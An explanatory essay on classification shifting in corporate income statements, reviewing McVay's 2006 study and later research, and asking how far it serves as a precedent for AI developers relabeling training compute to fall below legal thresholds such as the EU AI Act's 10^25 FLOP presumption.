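# Classification shifting in company accounts as a precedent for relabeling AI training compute

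## What classification shifting is, and what relabeling compute would mean

Classification shifting is a form of earnings management, the practice of presenting a company's results in a way that masks its real performance. A manager reports a cost on a different line of the income statement, which improves a subtotal that investors watch but leaves net income, the final profit figure, unchanged. Earlier research on earnings management had concentrated on two other methods, moving profit between years and cutting real spending. McVay (2006), in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, looked for this third method in nearly 77,000 annual company accounts.

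Something similar could happen in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers of large AI models use enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and some laws impose duties based on how much went into training a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) quotes the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer could relabel compute by recording part of that training as research, evaluation or ordinary use of a finished model. Its total compute use would stay the same, but the figure that matters in law would fall. The evidence on classification shifting comes from company accounts, so it applies to AI developers only as far as the two situations are alike.

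### The income statement and the subtotal that people watch

An income statement shows what a company earned and spent over a period, usually a quarter or a year. *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares it to a staircase. The top step is revenue, the value of what the company sold. The next step subtracts cost of goods sold, the materials and labor that went directly into the products. The step after that subtracts selling, general and administrative expenses, which are the costs of running the business as a whole, such as marketing and office salaries. The remainder is core earnings, the profit from ordinary business. Next come special items, which are gains or costs that the company shows as unusual or infrequent, such as a restructuring charge for closing a factory. Subtracting interest and tax then gives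 net income.

The SEC's *What is an income statement?* gives the example of a business with revenue of $835,000 that spends $250,000 on goods and $210,000 on overheads, leaving core earnings of $375,000. It has no special items, and its net income is $291,000 after $7,000 of interest and $77,000 of tax.

Analysts care about core earnings because they want to know what a company will earn next year. Wages and rent recur, but the cost of closing a factory usually does not. Citing earlier research, McVay notes that the closer a line is to sales on the income statement, the more permanent it tends to be, and the more weight investors give it. Analysts therefore tend to leave special items out of the earnings they forecast. A company that misses the forecast can see its share price drop sharply, especially if investors expected fast growth.

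Classification shifting can also help a company meet its loan terms. Many loan contracts require the borrower to keep some measure of operating profit above a set multiple of its interest payments, and some let the borrower add one-off charges back to that profit. Moving a cost into a special item may protect managers' bonuses too, because pay committees tend to leave one-time charges out of the calculation.

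Suppose a company has sales of $1,000 million. Analysts expect core earnings of $160 million, but its ordinary business has earned $150 million. In the same year, the company closes a plant at a cost of $50 million, which it properly reports as a restructuring charge. Before the company publishes its accounts, a manager moves $20 million of ordinary administrative costs into that charge.

| Million dollars | Correct accounts | After the shift |
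|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of goods sold | 600 | 600 |
| Selling, general and administrative expenses | 250 | 230 |
| **Core earnings** | **150** | **170** |
| Special item (restructuring charge) | 50 | 70 |
| Interest and tax | 30 | 30 |
| **Net income** | **70** | **70** |

The company now beats the forecast by $10 million when it should have missed it by $10 million, even though it has spent the same amount.

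Large one-time charges give managers plenty of room to misclassify ordinary expenses. McVay suggests that they can book normal severance pay as a restructuring cost, or attribute more legal and administrative costs to a merger than it caused. A charge for repairing the year-2000 computer bug might include the salaries of permanent technical staff. The SEC determined that the food company Borden had put $192 million of marketing expenses into a restructuring charge.

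Classification shifting differs from openly publishing a second profit figure. Many companies report a non-GAAP measure, a figure they define themselves that leaves out items included under accounting standards (GAAP, or "generally accepted accounting principles", is the American set). In 2001 Cisco Systems reported a $2.77 billion write-off of inventory within cost of goods sold, then left it out of the adjusted earnings in its press release. Anyone who disagreed with Cisco could deduct the write-off again. Outsiders can't make the same correction for the $20 million in the example, because the company's accounts don't separate it from the $50 million that the plant closure actually cost.

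### Lines, years and real spending

The manager had two other ways to reach the forecast with the same $20 million.

One is to move the cost into other years. Companies charge most costs against profit at once, which accountants call expensing. When a cost buys something that will last, such as machinery, they record an asset and charge part of its cost each year, which accountants call capitalizing. If the manager wrongly treats the $20 million as an asset with a four-year life, this year's charge is only $5 million, and profit before tax is $15 million higher. Each of the next three years also carries a $5 million charge, so the total over the four years is still $20 million. McVay calls this payback one-to-one, because each dollar of profit borrowed from the future lowers future profit by a dollar.

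The company could also actually cut spending, for instance by canceling $20 million of research or advertising. This raises both core earnings and profit before tax by $20 million. The accounts are accurate and the manager has broken no accounting rule, so the risk of detection is low, but the company may lose income that spending would have brought in.

Shifting a cost between lines avoids both penalties. Net income does not change, so later profits do not have to fall to make up for it, and the company does not have to give up any projects. The shift does breach accounting standards, but auditors have less reason to examine a choice that leaves net income unchanged, and the paperwork behind an expense may be too general to show which line it belongs on. But because the $20 million was an ordinary cost, it appears again the next year among administrative expenses, and core earnings fall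 back to their true level unless the company has another special item to put it in. Researchers use statistical tests to look for this fall.

### Training, inference and FLOP

A large AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numerical values. Training sets those values by running the model over large amounts of data and correcting them a little at a time. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, for instance to a customer's question. Both consist mainly of additions and multiplications on specialized chips, which are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation.

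The European figure of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten trillion trillion such operations. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into money by multiplying the chip-hours a run needs by the hourly rent. They assume a chip with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run achieves 15 to 35 percent, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost between $12 million and $56 million. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A run that just reaches the European threshold would cost at most about a thousandth of that.

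Over the same months, one set of chips might do a single large training run, do several small ones, or run a finished model for customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, separates "compute accounting", which estimates how much compute a customer used, from "workload classification", which establishes what the customer used it for.

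So a developer's total for the year is whatever its chips did, and the headings decide how much of it belongs to one model. Here is an invented developer, with amounts in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so that the European line stands at 10:

| 10²⁴ FLOP in one year | All training recorded as training | Part recorded as research |
|---|---|---|
| **Training of model A** | **11** | **9** |
| Training of other models | 4 | 4 |
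| Research and evaluation | 20 | 22 |
| Inference | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | **60** | **60** |

Model A is above the threshold in the first column and below it in the second. The choice of heading matters only for models near the threshold, much as $20 million matters most to a company about to narrowly miss its forecast. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated the training compute of GPT-4o at between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵. A model at several times the threshold would stay above it even if a fifth of its compute were moved to another heading.

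Real budgets include a great deal of compute besides inference and the final training runs of released models. Documents that OpenAI shared with investors, later seen by journalists, put its 2024 costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, using projections for the last quarter. Epoch could not tell how OpenAI separated training from research, so it combined the two. OpenAI had also spread the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch assumed two years and doubled that figure, which brought its estimate of research and development compute to about $5 billion. Even the yearly total therefore depended on whether OpenAI expensed or capitalized its research costs.

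Denain and Wu attribute 9.6 percent of that $5 billion to the final training runs of released models. The shares are 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest included trial runs, machine-generated training data and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample and the error bars are wide, but final runs account for less than half of the total at each.

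Which of two models used more training compute can depend on what is counted. The title of Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* refers only to the final run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

Both counts are honest, which is a problem for the idea of relabeling. A charge is misclassified only if some standard puts it elsewhere. Accountants have a definition of a special item, and although people argue about exactly what it covers, an auditor can check a charge against it. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only two open sets of guidelines for counting compute, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a draft from the European Commission. They also accept that some cases are gray areas, such as basic research into a technique that a later model happens to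 use. A developer that leaves such research out of a model's count has not misclassified anything unless a rule requires including it.

### Where the parallel first fails

Classification shifting is a good parallel for relabeling compute insofar as both take something out of a category that outsiders watch. Taking a cost out of a profit subtotal raises the subtotal, because costs reduce profit, whereas taking compute out of training lowers the training total.

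The motives are less alike. Managers nearly always want core earnings to be high, whereas an AI developer can have reasons to push its training compute figure either way. A developer that has or wants shareholders gains from showing little compute in cost of revenue, the direct cost of what it sold, because serving customers then looks more profitable. The obvious place to move that compute is research and training, which raises the training figure. A legal threshold for training compute gives the developer a reason to lower it.

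Forecasts start afresh every year, and the administrative costs that a company hid in a special item come back, which helps researchers find classification shifting. The European compute count is cumulative and belongs to one model, so operations that a developer leaves out do not reappear in the next period, and researchers would not have that sign to look for.

The biggest difference from company accounts is that a compute count may have no audited total. Auditors examine a company's accounts as a whole, and every dollar that leaves administrative expenses must appear on another line, because the lines must still produce the same net income. Someone who suspects that $20 million is missing from overheads therefore knows that it is elsewhere in the accounts. A developer, however, can report the compute used to train one model without giving a total for the year. Casper and colleagues want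 developers to file an itemized, auditable report that lists each activity in a model's development, with its compute and the grounds for any estimate or exemption. Such a report would expose a doubtful exemption, but an omitted activity would be harder to notice because the list for one project would still add up without it.

Some compute totals are available in dollars. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), citing the company's stock market filing, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion from January to September 2026. But the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource" and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Spending is also a poor measure of operations.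 Within Denain and Wu's range for chip utilization in training runs, the same spending could buy more than twice as many FLOP at the top as at the bottom. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar of research compute probably buys fewer operations than a dollar of training.

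## Statistical evidence that firms move ordinary costs into special items

Outsiders cannot see whether a restructuring charge contains ordinary costs, so researchers estimate what each company's core earnings should have been. They then check whether companies with large special items tend to report more than the estimate. McVay built a model for this, and later researchers have either used it or tried to fix it.

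### Predicting core earnings

McVay used data from 1988 to 2003 in Compustat, a database of company accounts. Her tests need data from the year before and the year after, so they cover 1989 to 2002. She dropped companies with sales below $1 million, companies that had changed the end of their financial year, and any industry with fewer than 15 companies in a given year. That left 76,901 company-years (one company's accounts for one year), about 31 percent of which contained a special item that reduced profit. She ignored special items that increased profit.

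She measured core earnings as a share of sales, so 0.15 means 15 cents of core earnings per dollar of sales. She did not subtract depreciation, the yearly charge for machinery and buildings that a company has capitalized. Depreciation falls automatically after a company writes down a factory, so subtracting it would have raised core earnings for a reason unrelated to shifting.

For each industry in each year, she then ran a regression, a calculation that finds the weights with which a set of known quantities best predicts another. Her equation was:

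core earnings this year = *a* + *b*₁ (core earnings last year) + *b*₂ (asset turnover) + *b*₃ (accruals last year) + *b*₄ (accruals this year) + *b*₅ (sales growth) + *b*₆ (sales growth, if negative) + residual

Last year's core earnings matter most, because profit margins change slowly. The median weight over 599 regressions was 0.74, so a company that earned 10 cents more per dollar of sales than its rivals last year should earn about 7.4 cents more this year. Asset turnover is sales divided by the net assets used in the business. Companies with high turnover tend to have thin margins, and a restructuring company may be changing its mix of turnover and margin. Turnover added little within an industry, and it was statistically significant in only 36 percent of the regressions.

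Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. A sale on credit adds to profit before any cash arrives, and a write-down cuts profit without any cash leaving. Last year's accruals have a weight of −0.18, because profit that has not yet turned into cash is less likely to last. This year's accruals have a weight of +0.18, because accruals are usually high in very good years and low in very bad ones.

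Sales growth has a weight of 0.05, since fixed costs take a smaller share of each dollar as sales rise. When sales fall, the weight increases by 0.21, because companies find it harder to cut costs than to add them. Together these variables accounted for about 78 percent of the variation in core earnings in the median regression.

McVay subtracted predicted core earnings from reported core earnings and called the residual unexpected core earnings. She excluded each company when estimating the weights for its prediction, so that its own figures could not influence that prediction.

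The invented company with sales of $1,000 million moved $20 million of overheads into the cost of closing a plant. In this example, its sales were flat, it earned 16 cents per dollar of sales last year, its asset turnover is 2, its accruals were minus 5 percent of sales in both years, and it paid for the closure in cash. With McVay's median weights and a constant of 0.03, predicted core earnings are about $144 million. Correctly reported core earnings would be $150 million, $6 million above the prediction. The shift raises them to $170 million, $26 million above the prediction.

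### Two tests on special items

A company can beat its prediction for many reasons, so a single gap of $26 million is weak evidence of shifting. McVay tested whether companies with larger special items tend to have larger gaps. Over the whole sample, each extra dollar of special items was associated with 2.2 cents of unexpected core earnings. The t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, was 4.61, and researchers usually regard values above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance.

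McVay estimates that about 2.2 percent of reported special items were ordinary operating costs, an average of $287,000 per company-year, or roughly half a cent per share. For the 8,043 company-years with special items of at least 5 percent of sales, the estimated average is $1.66 million, or almost three cents per share. Analysts forecast earnings per share to the cent, so three cents can be enough for a company to meet a forecast it would otherwise have missed.

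The raw figures show the opposite pattern. Companies with large special items lost an average of 14 cents per dollar of sales, while the others earned 9.5 cents, because companies that close plants and write off assets are usually doing badly. They look better than expected only after the prediction accounts for this, so the evidence for shifting depends on how accurately it does so.

The 2.2 cents could also reflect a real and immediate gain in efficiency, such as from closing an unprofitable plant. A real gain should last, whereas a hidden cost should return to core earnings the following year. To check for this, McVay used a similar equation to predict the change in core earnings from one year to the next. Each dollar of special items was associated with an unpredicted fall in core earnings of 1.0 cent the next year, and of 2.5 cents among companies with large special items.

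Only about half of the gain disappeared in the full sample, possibly because companies also put some of next year's costs into this year's special item, which makes next year look better and masks part of the fall. Companies may also shift costs again the following year. Eastman Kodak reported "nonrecurring" losses in ten out of twelve years. About 16 percent of the companies in the sample had special items two years running, and McVay found no fall for them that she could distinguish from zero. For companies with no special item in the second year, the fall was 2.6 cents, slightly more than the original gain.

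She also read the accounts of large companies by hand, because Compustat adds all special items together, including some that can't easily hide wages or legal fees, such as a loss on the sale of a building. Her sample was 190 company-years between 1996 and 2000, all from the S&P 500 index of large American companies and all with big special items. She separated write-offs of property and goodwill (the premium paid for an acquired business) and losses on asset sales from everything else, such as restructuring and merger costs. Each dollar in the second group, which could hide ordinary costs, was associated with 27 cents of unexpected core earnings, followed by a fall of 13 cents the next year. For the write-offs and asset-sale losses, the gain was 2 cents, which could easily have been chance, and core earnings rose the next year.

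The contrast between the two kinds of item is the best evidence in the paper, because a general fault in the prediction would probably have affected both. But the contrast comes from a small sample, and the two figures, 27 cents and 2.2 cents, are too far apart for either to represent special items in general.

### Just meeting the forecast

If managers shift costs to please analysts, companies that only just met their forecast should have done it more. Earnings matched the forecast or beat it by one cent in 20,606 of the 42,464 company-years for which McVay had forecasts. These company-years had 4.2 cents of unexpected core earnings per dollar of special items, compared with 1.5 cents for the rest.

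Since fast-growing companies have the most to lose from a missed forecast, McVay looked separately at the fifth of companies with the highest market value relative to the book value of their net assets. For those that had just met the forecast, the figure was 16.2 cents.

| Company-years | Number | Unexpected core earnings per dollar of special items | Unexpected change the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
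| All | 76,901 | +2.2 cents | −1.0 cents |
| Special items of at least 5 percent of sales | 8,043 | +2.2 cents | −2.5 cents |
| Did not just meet the forecast | 21,858 | +1.5 cents | −0.3 cents |
| Just met the forecast | 20,606 | +4.2 cents | −3.2 cents |
| Just met the forecast, high growth | 4,800 | +16.2 cents | −7.5 cents |

Nearly half of the companies with forecasts count as having just met them, so the group must include many that did not need to shift costs, which probably dilutes the result. When McVay replaced this group with all companies that met or beat their forecast by any margin, the extra effect disappeared. The pattern therefore depends on being close to the forecast, not on good performance in general.

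This part of the evidence bears most directly on compute thresholds. It suggests that people who can choose a label take advantage of that choice most when a small change would put them on the right side of a threshold. But managers know the analysts' forecast before they close the accounts, and they have a whole year's costs to choose from. A developer has the same advantage only if it can decide which compute to count after it knows the total.

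### The problem with accruals

McVay reported a weakness in her own model. It uses accruals, among other variables, to predict core earnings, and special items are often accruals.

Suppose instead that the invented company's $50 million charge was a write-down of machinery rather than a cash payment for the closure. Its accruals fall by another $50 million. With a weight of 0.18, predicted core earnings drop by $9 million, from $144 million to $135 million. The company's correct core earnings of $150 million now exceed the prediction by $15 million instead of $6 million, although nobody has moved any cost. A larger write-down produces a larger false gain, which the regression on special items would count as classification shifting.

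McVay kept current accruals in the model because she needed some sign of how bad the year had been. To see how much depended on this choice, she estimated the model again in three other ways:

| Accruals used in the prediction | Unexpected core earnings per dollar of special items | Unexpected change the next year |
|---|---|---|
| All accruals (the main model) | +2.2 cents | −1.0 cents |
| All accruals except a rough estimate of special items that were accruals | −3.2 cents | +1.0 cents |
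| Accruals before any special items | −6.9 cents | +5.2 cents |
| None | −17.4 cents | +6.0 cents |

The result changes sign in the other three versions. Taken literally, they show that companies with special items had worse core earnings than expected and then recovered. McVay thinks these versions set expected earnings too high for companies in trouble, so the effect of a terrible year hides any sign of shifting. When she used the version without accruals but allowed companies with core earnings of zero or more to differ from the rest, she found a gain of 4.1 cents for them.

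Some of her other findings also hold without accruals. In the 190 hand-checked company-years, the special items that could hide ordinary costs still went with a gain, now of 9 cents, followed by a fall of 26 cents. The gain could be chance (t-statistic 1.44), but the fall is much clearer. Companies that just met the forecast still did better than the rest, by 4.8 cents per dollar of special items, although their total was negative, at −17.5 cents. The comparisons between groups therefore hold up fairly well, but the overall level depends on the choice of model, so the figure of 2.2 cents is a poor guide to how much cost American companies moved.

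McVay asked other researchers to improve the prediction. Fan, Barua and colleagues (2010), in *Managing Earnings Using Classification Shifting*, replaced it with one that does not depend on accruals arising from special items, and applied it to quarterly accounts. They found that companies were more likely to shift costs in the fourth quarter than in the other three, as one would expect, because the fourth quarter is a manager's last chance to reach a target for the year. They also found more evidence of shifting among companies trying to reach one of several earnings benchmarks.

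Fan and colleagues found more classification shifting among companies that seemed to have little room left to manage accruals. A company can borrow only so much profit from future years, so managers who have reached that limit should turn to classification shifting if they treat it as a substitute. Bad predictions could produce the same pattern only if they went wrong for these companies in particular, and especially in the fourth quarter. That is possible, since companies short of room for accruals may differ from others in ways the model doesn't capture, but it would be a much more specific failure than the one McVay reported.

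Abdalla and Clubb (2024), in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*, tested the objection that including accruals biases the model. Using a version that also controls for other sources of error, they rejected the hypothesis of bias and found strong evidence of shifting. Ordinary costs recur, unlike genuine one-off charges, so a good estimate of the shifted costs should help predict later earnings differently from the rest of the special item, and their estimates did so.

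The $9 million in the example is a bias only if the write-down carries no information about the company's ordinary business. Companies often write down a plant because its products have stopped selling. When that happens, the year probably was worse than last year's earnings suggested, and a lower prediction is correct. Whether accruals distort the model therefore depends on how closely write-downs follow poor trading, which has to be measured. Abdalla and Clubb's evidence suggests that the distortion is not serious, and Fan and colleagues, who removed its source, reached the same conclusion about shifting.

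### Spending cuts that look like shifting

A company might close a plant in a bad year and also stop advertising for twelve months. Its core earnings would be higher than the model predicts, because the model does not include the advertising cut. When the company started advertising again the next year, core earnings would fall. Its accounts would show the same rise and fall that McVay took as a sign of classification shifting, even though the company had classified every cost correctly.

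She tested in two ways whether spending cuts by struggling companies explained the effect. If they did, the effect should appear only among the worst performers, but when she divided the companies into five groups by performance, it appeared in all of them. She also added changes in research and development spending to the regression as an indicator of cuts in general, and the results stayed much the same. However, this left cuts to advertising, training and maintenance largely unexamined.

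In *Classification Shifting*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, Nagar and Sen (2016) controlled for management decisions that affect discretionary spending or inventory. Inventory matters because a factory that makes more goods than it can sell spreads its fixed costs over more units, which lowers the cost of each unit sold and raises core earnings without any misclassification. With these controls, Nagar and Sen still found classification shifting in American accounts from 1990 to 2010, with more of it after 2001.

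They also concluded that McVay's model seems to overstate the amount of shifting, because it does not allow enough for poor performance, and the sample probably contains many poor performers. McVay had argued that her tests give a lower bound, since they can't detect a company that puts the same costs into special items every year. Her estimate may miss permanent shifting of the Kodak kind and still be inflated by spending cuts and distress. The evidence that some shifting happens is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size.

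### Whether investors noticed

McVay tested whether shifting misled investors by looking at share returns over a year that began four months after the end of the financial year, by which time investors would normally have had the accounts. Shares in companies that had both large special items and high unexpected core earnings returned an estimated 9.6 percent less than other factors would suggest. She takes this as some evidence that investors were disappointed when the hidden costs recurred. The estimate is weak, with a t-statistic of 1.80, and she found no significant effect when she included companies that analysts did not follow. For 1996 to 2002, when adjusted profit figures were attracting more attention, the estimate was 19.1 percent and the statistical evidence was somewhat stronger.

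Abdalla and Clubb, by contrast, found that investors broadly gave the shifted costs the right weight. They used a modified version of the usual test of market rationality in accounting research, which compares how well each part of a company's earnings predicts future earnings with the weight that part seems to have in the share price. Investors may have misjudged the rest of the special items, but further analysis led Abdalla and Clubb to think that the unusual returns there reflected risk.

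If they are right, investors may lose less from classification shifting than McVay's figures imply. Investors can pay less for shares when earnings look too good, but a compute threshold imposes duties based on the compute figure itself, and no market price corrects that figure if it is understated.

### Other places to put a cost

Companies can also shift costs into discontinued operations, a separate line for businesses they have sold or closed or are about to sell or close. Barua, Lin and Sbaraglia (2010), in *Earnings management using discontinued operations*, applied a method similar to McVay's to this line. They found evidence that companies moved operating costs into loss-making discontinued operations, and that managers did so to meet or beat analysts' forecasts. After SFAS 144, a US accounting standard on the disposal of long-lived assets, was introduced, companies reported discontinued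 operations more often but shifted less into them.

Managers do not seem to shift ordinary costs into discontinued operations that make a profit. Kaplan, Kenchington and Wenzel (2020), in *The Valuation of Discontinued Operations and Its Effect on Classification Shifting*, attribute this to the effect on the sale price. A buyer probably cares more about the earnings of a profitable business than about those of a loss-making one, so loading extra costs onto a profitable business could reduce the proceeds. On this account, classification shifting sometimes costs the firm money, and managers avoid it when it does.

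A large company also divides its results into segments, one for each line of business. McVay cites Givoly, Hayn and D'Souza (1999), who found evidence that managers move income to the segments where investors pay most for each dollar of profit. Managers have similar discretion over head-office costs. Many companies put costs that they do not charge to any business under a heading such as "corporate and other", and moving a cost there makes the named businesses look more profitable without changing the company's total profit. There is often no single correct way to divide a shared cost, so this case is closer than the restructuring example to the problem of dividing a developer's shared chips between models.

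Managers can also change how they present revenue and gains. A company that sells a building at a profit might include the gain in ordinary revenue or subtract it from overheads. McVay mentions that IBM subtracted gains on asset sales from its selling, general and administrative expenses, which made those expenses look smaller. She also cites Davis (2002), who found some evidence that internet companies increased their revenue and cost of sales by the same amount. A website that sells a $300 airline ticket for a $20 commission, for example, could report $300 of revenue and $280 of costs. Its profit is the same either way, but investors at the time were paying close attention to internet companies' revenue. According to *Factors affecting the choice of core earnings management tool*, whether a company misclassifies expenses or revenue depends largely on its size and age.

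Similar behavior predates special items. Under older American rules, companies could present some borderline losses as either ordinary or extraordinary, and Barnea, Ronen and Sadan (1976) concluded that managers used this choice to make ordinary earnings look smoother. British companies seem to have done something similar after moving to international accounting standards, which regulate disclosure of non-recurring items less closely than the old British standards did. *Managing earnings using classification shifting: UK evidence* found that managers were more likely to use their discretion over these items after the change, whereas earlier research had found only weak evidence of misclassification before it.

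### Thousands of companies and one company

All of these studies look for a pattern across many accounts, and none can establish that a particular company put a particular cost on the wrong line, because the effect is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between companies. Among companies with large special items, those items average 22 percent of sales. At 2.2 cents per dollar, the expected gain in core earnings for a company at that average is about half a percent of sales. The standard deviation of unexpected core earnings, which measures how much companies' core earnings typically differ from predicted core earnings, is about 15 percent of sales, or thirty times as much. In McVay's main regression, differences in special items accounted for only 0.03 percent of the variation.

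The average also doesn't show how shifting is distributed. Two cents per dollar could mean that nearly every company with a special item pads it slightly, or that one in ten moves 22 cents and the others move nothing. An auditor or regulator would want to respond very differently to each case. The larger effects among companies that just met a forecast suggest that shifting is concentrated, but they are still averages over thousands of company-years, many of which probably involved no shifting.

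A regulator might use such a model to choose which accounts to inspect first. A company with core earnings far above the model's prediction, a large restructuring charge, and a forecast it met by a cent is more likely to have shifted costs than one picked at random. But most of the gap between actual and predicted earnings would usually have some other cause, and only the invoices and payroll records behind the charge could show whether it included ordinary costs.

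Even this limited use is not yet possible for compute. McVay made predictions only for industries with at least 15 companies in a given year, and it took her nearly 77,000 company-years to detect an effect of two cents. Only a small number of companies train models near 10²⁵ FLOP, and few have disclosed how they divide their compute among training, research and inference. A model's compute also varies with design choices that outsiders can't see, so a low figure could come from a more efficient method as easily as from unreported compute.

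## Evidence from research and development, where the label is a judgment

An auditor with the invoices can check whether the costs in a restructuring charge came from restructuring. Research and development (R&D) costs are harder to check. An engineer who tests a new alloy might be looking for a new product, improving one already on sale or dealing with a customer's complaint, and her timesheet could look the same in all three cases. An AI developer has a similar problem classifying an experiment that improved one model and also taught its staff something they will use in the next.

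Companies sometimes gain from reporting more R&D and sometimes from reporting less, depending on accounting rules and tax laws. These differ between countries and occasionally change suddenly, so researchers can look at whether companies label spending differently when the incentive changes.

### The American rule

Under ASC 730, the American accounting standard for R&D, companies must charge almost all of it to profit at once. The reason, according to Shen (2013), is that nobody can predict the benefits of research well. The standard defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that might lead to a new or much better product, and development as turning that knowledge into a plan or design. Two lists of examples follow the definitions. These are some of them:

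| Normally R&D | Normally not R&D |
|---|---|
| Laboratory research aimed at new knowledge | Quality control during commercial production |
| Tests to find or compare possible products | Routine work to improve an existing product |
| Building and testing prototypes | Seasonal design changes |
| Running a pilot plant too small for commercial production | Adapting an existing product to one customer's needs |

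An American company that moves an ordinary cost into R&D does not change its net income, because both kinds of cost reduce profit in the same year. Moving costs into special items also leaves net income unchanged, but the motive is different. Shen cites earlier findings that investors value a dollar of R&D more highly than a dollar of other operating expenses, because they see R&D as an investment. A company that moves $10 million of routine engineering into R&D therefore reports the same profit but appears to be investing more.

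### Six criteria for capitalizing development

Many other countries use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which treats research and development differently from each other. Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), or IAS 38, research is original investigation in the hope of new scientific or technical knowledge, and companies must expense it. Development is the use of such knowledge in a plan or design for something new or substantially improved, before commercial production or use begins. A company must capitalize development, but only from the date when it can demonstrate all six of the following:

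| What the company must demonstrate | Likely evidence | Share of management's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| It is technically feasible to complete the asset | Prototype tests, engineers' reports | Large: the company's own staff make the forecast |
| The company intends to complete the asset and use or sell it | Budgets, board minutes | Almost total |
| It is able to use or sell the asset | Licenses, permits, sales channels | Moderate |
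| The asset will probably bring economic benefits, for instance because a market for it exists | Orders, sales forecasts | Large |
| It has the technical, financial and other resources to finish | A business plan, a lender's offer of funds | Moderate |
| It can reliably measure what it spends on the asset | Costing records | Small |

Only the measurement of spending depends mainly on records that an auditor can test. A lender's offer is good outside evidence of funding, but managers write the business plan and the sales forecast, and nobody outside the company can observe what they intend.

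Formally, a company that meets all six criteria must capitalize the cost. But a manager who would rather expense it only needs to doubt one criterion, while capitalizing it requires evidence for all six. When a project is going reasonably well, the evidence will often support either treatment.

IAS 38 also lists examples, which are more precise than its definitions. Searching for alternative materials or products and choosing among them is research, while designing, building and testing the chosen alternative is development. Two identical tests of a pump can therefore belong to different phases, depending on whether the company had already settled on that design. If a company cannot separate the two phases of a project, it must treat all the spending as research.

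### One project under both rules

Suppose a company spends $30 million developing a new pump. In the first year it spends $10 million comparing designs and materials. In the second it chooses a design and spends $20 million, at an even rate, building and testing prototypes. The pump goes on sale at the start of the third year, and the company expects to sell it for five years.

Both years' work is R&D under ASC 730, so an American company would expense it all. Under IAS 38, the treatment depends on when the company can first show that the six criteria are met. If that date is July 1 of the second year, the company capitalizes the $10 million it spends from then on and charges $2 million in each of the next five years. If it is April 1, the company capitalizes $15 million and charges $3 million a year.

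| Charge against profit, million dollars | ASC 730 | IAS 38, criteria met on July 1 | IAS 38, criteria met on April 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Each of years 3 to 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** | **30** |

A three-month difference in the date raises profit before tax by $5 million in the second year. Later profits are lower by the same total, as happens whenever a company moves a cost between years. Classifying a cost as research or development under IAS 38 therefore affects the timing of profit, unlike the American choice between R&D and ordinary expenses.

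The IASB limits this choice in two ways. A company cannot later capitalize costs that it has already expensed, so a manager cannot use them to raise a disappointing year's profit. The company also has to write the asset down if the asset is worth less than its recorded cost. In the IASB's example, a company has spent 2,100 currency units on a new production process since meeting the criteria, but the process is worth only 1,900, so the company deducts the other 200 from profit.

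### The American exceptions for software

American companies can capitalize some software costs, despite ASC 730. If they plan to sell or license a program, they expense the cost until they have established that it is technically feasible, usually with a detailed design or a working model. They then capitalize the remaining production costs until release. Many developers don't have a working model until shortly before release, so they capitalize very little.

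A separate rule covers software for a company's own use, which includes many programs that customers use online without receiving a copy. The older version divided a project into three stages. Companies expensed the preliminary work of comparing options, capitalized most of the coding and testing, and expensed user training and maintenance.

In September 2025 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American standards, removed the stages. Companies will start capitalizing once management has authorized the project and committed the money, and the software will probably be finished and used as intended. They must wait if there is significant uncertainty about the development, for example because important features are new and unproven. The change takes effect for financial years beginning after December 15, 2027, though companies can adopt it earlier.

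The stages had become a poor fit because many programmers now plan, write and test software in short, repeated cycles. But the new rule looks at how likely the programmers are to succeed instead of what they are doing. An outsider could usually tell what they were doing from project records, while estimating their chance of success depends more on management's opinion.

### Manipulation or information

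Discretion over capitalizing can help investors, because managers know better than outsiders which projects are likely to work and can share some of that knowledge by capitalizing the good ones. But they can also capitalize a doubtful project to raise this year's profit. If managers mainly use the choice to inform investors, companies that capitalize should do better in later years. If they mainly use it to raise profit, capitalizing should be most common among companies that need only a little more profit to reach a target.

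French evidence does not favor the first explanation. Cazavan-Jeny, Jeanjean and Joos (2011), in *Accounting choice and future performance*, studied listed French companies when French rules let them choose between expensing and capitalizing. Companies that capitalized generally performed no better afterward than those that expensed, and sometimes worse, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups.

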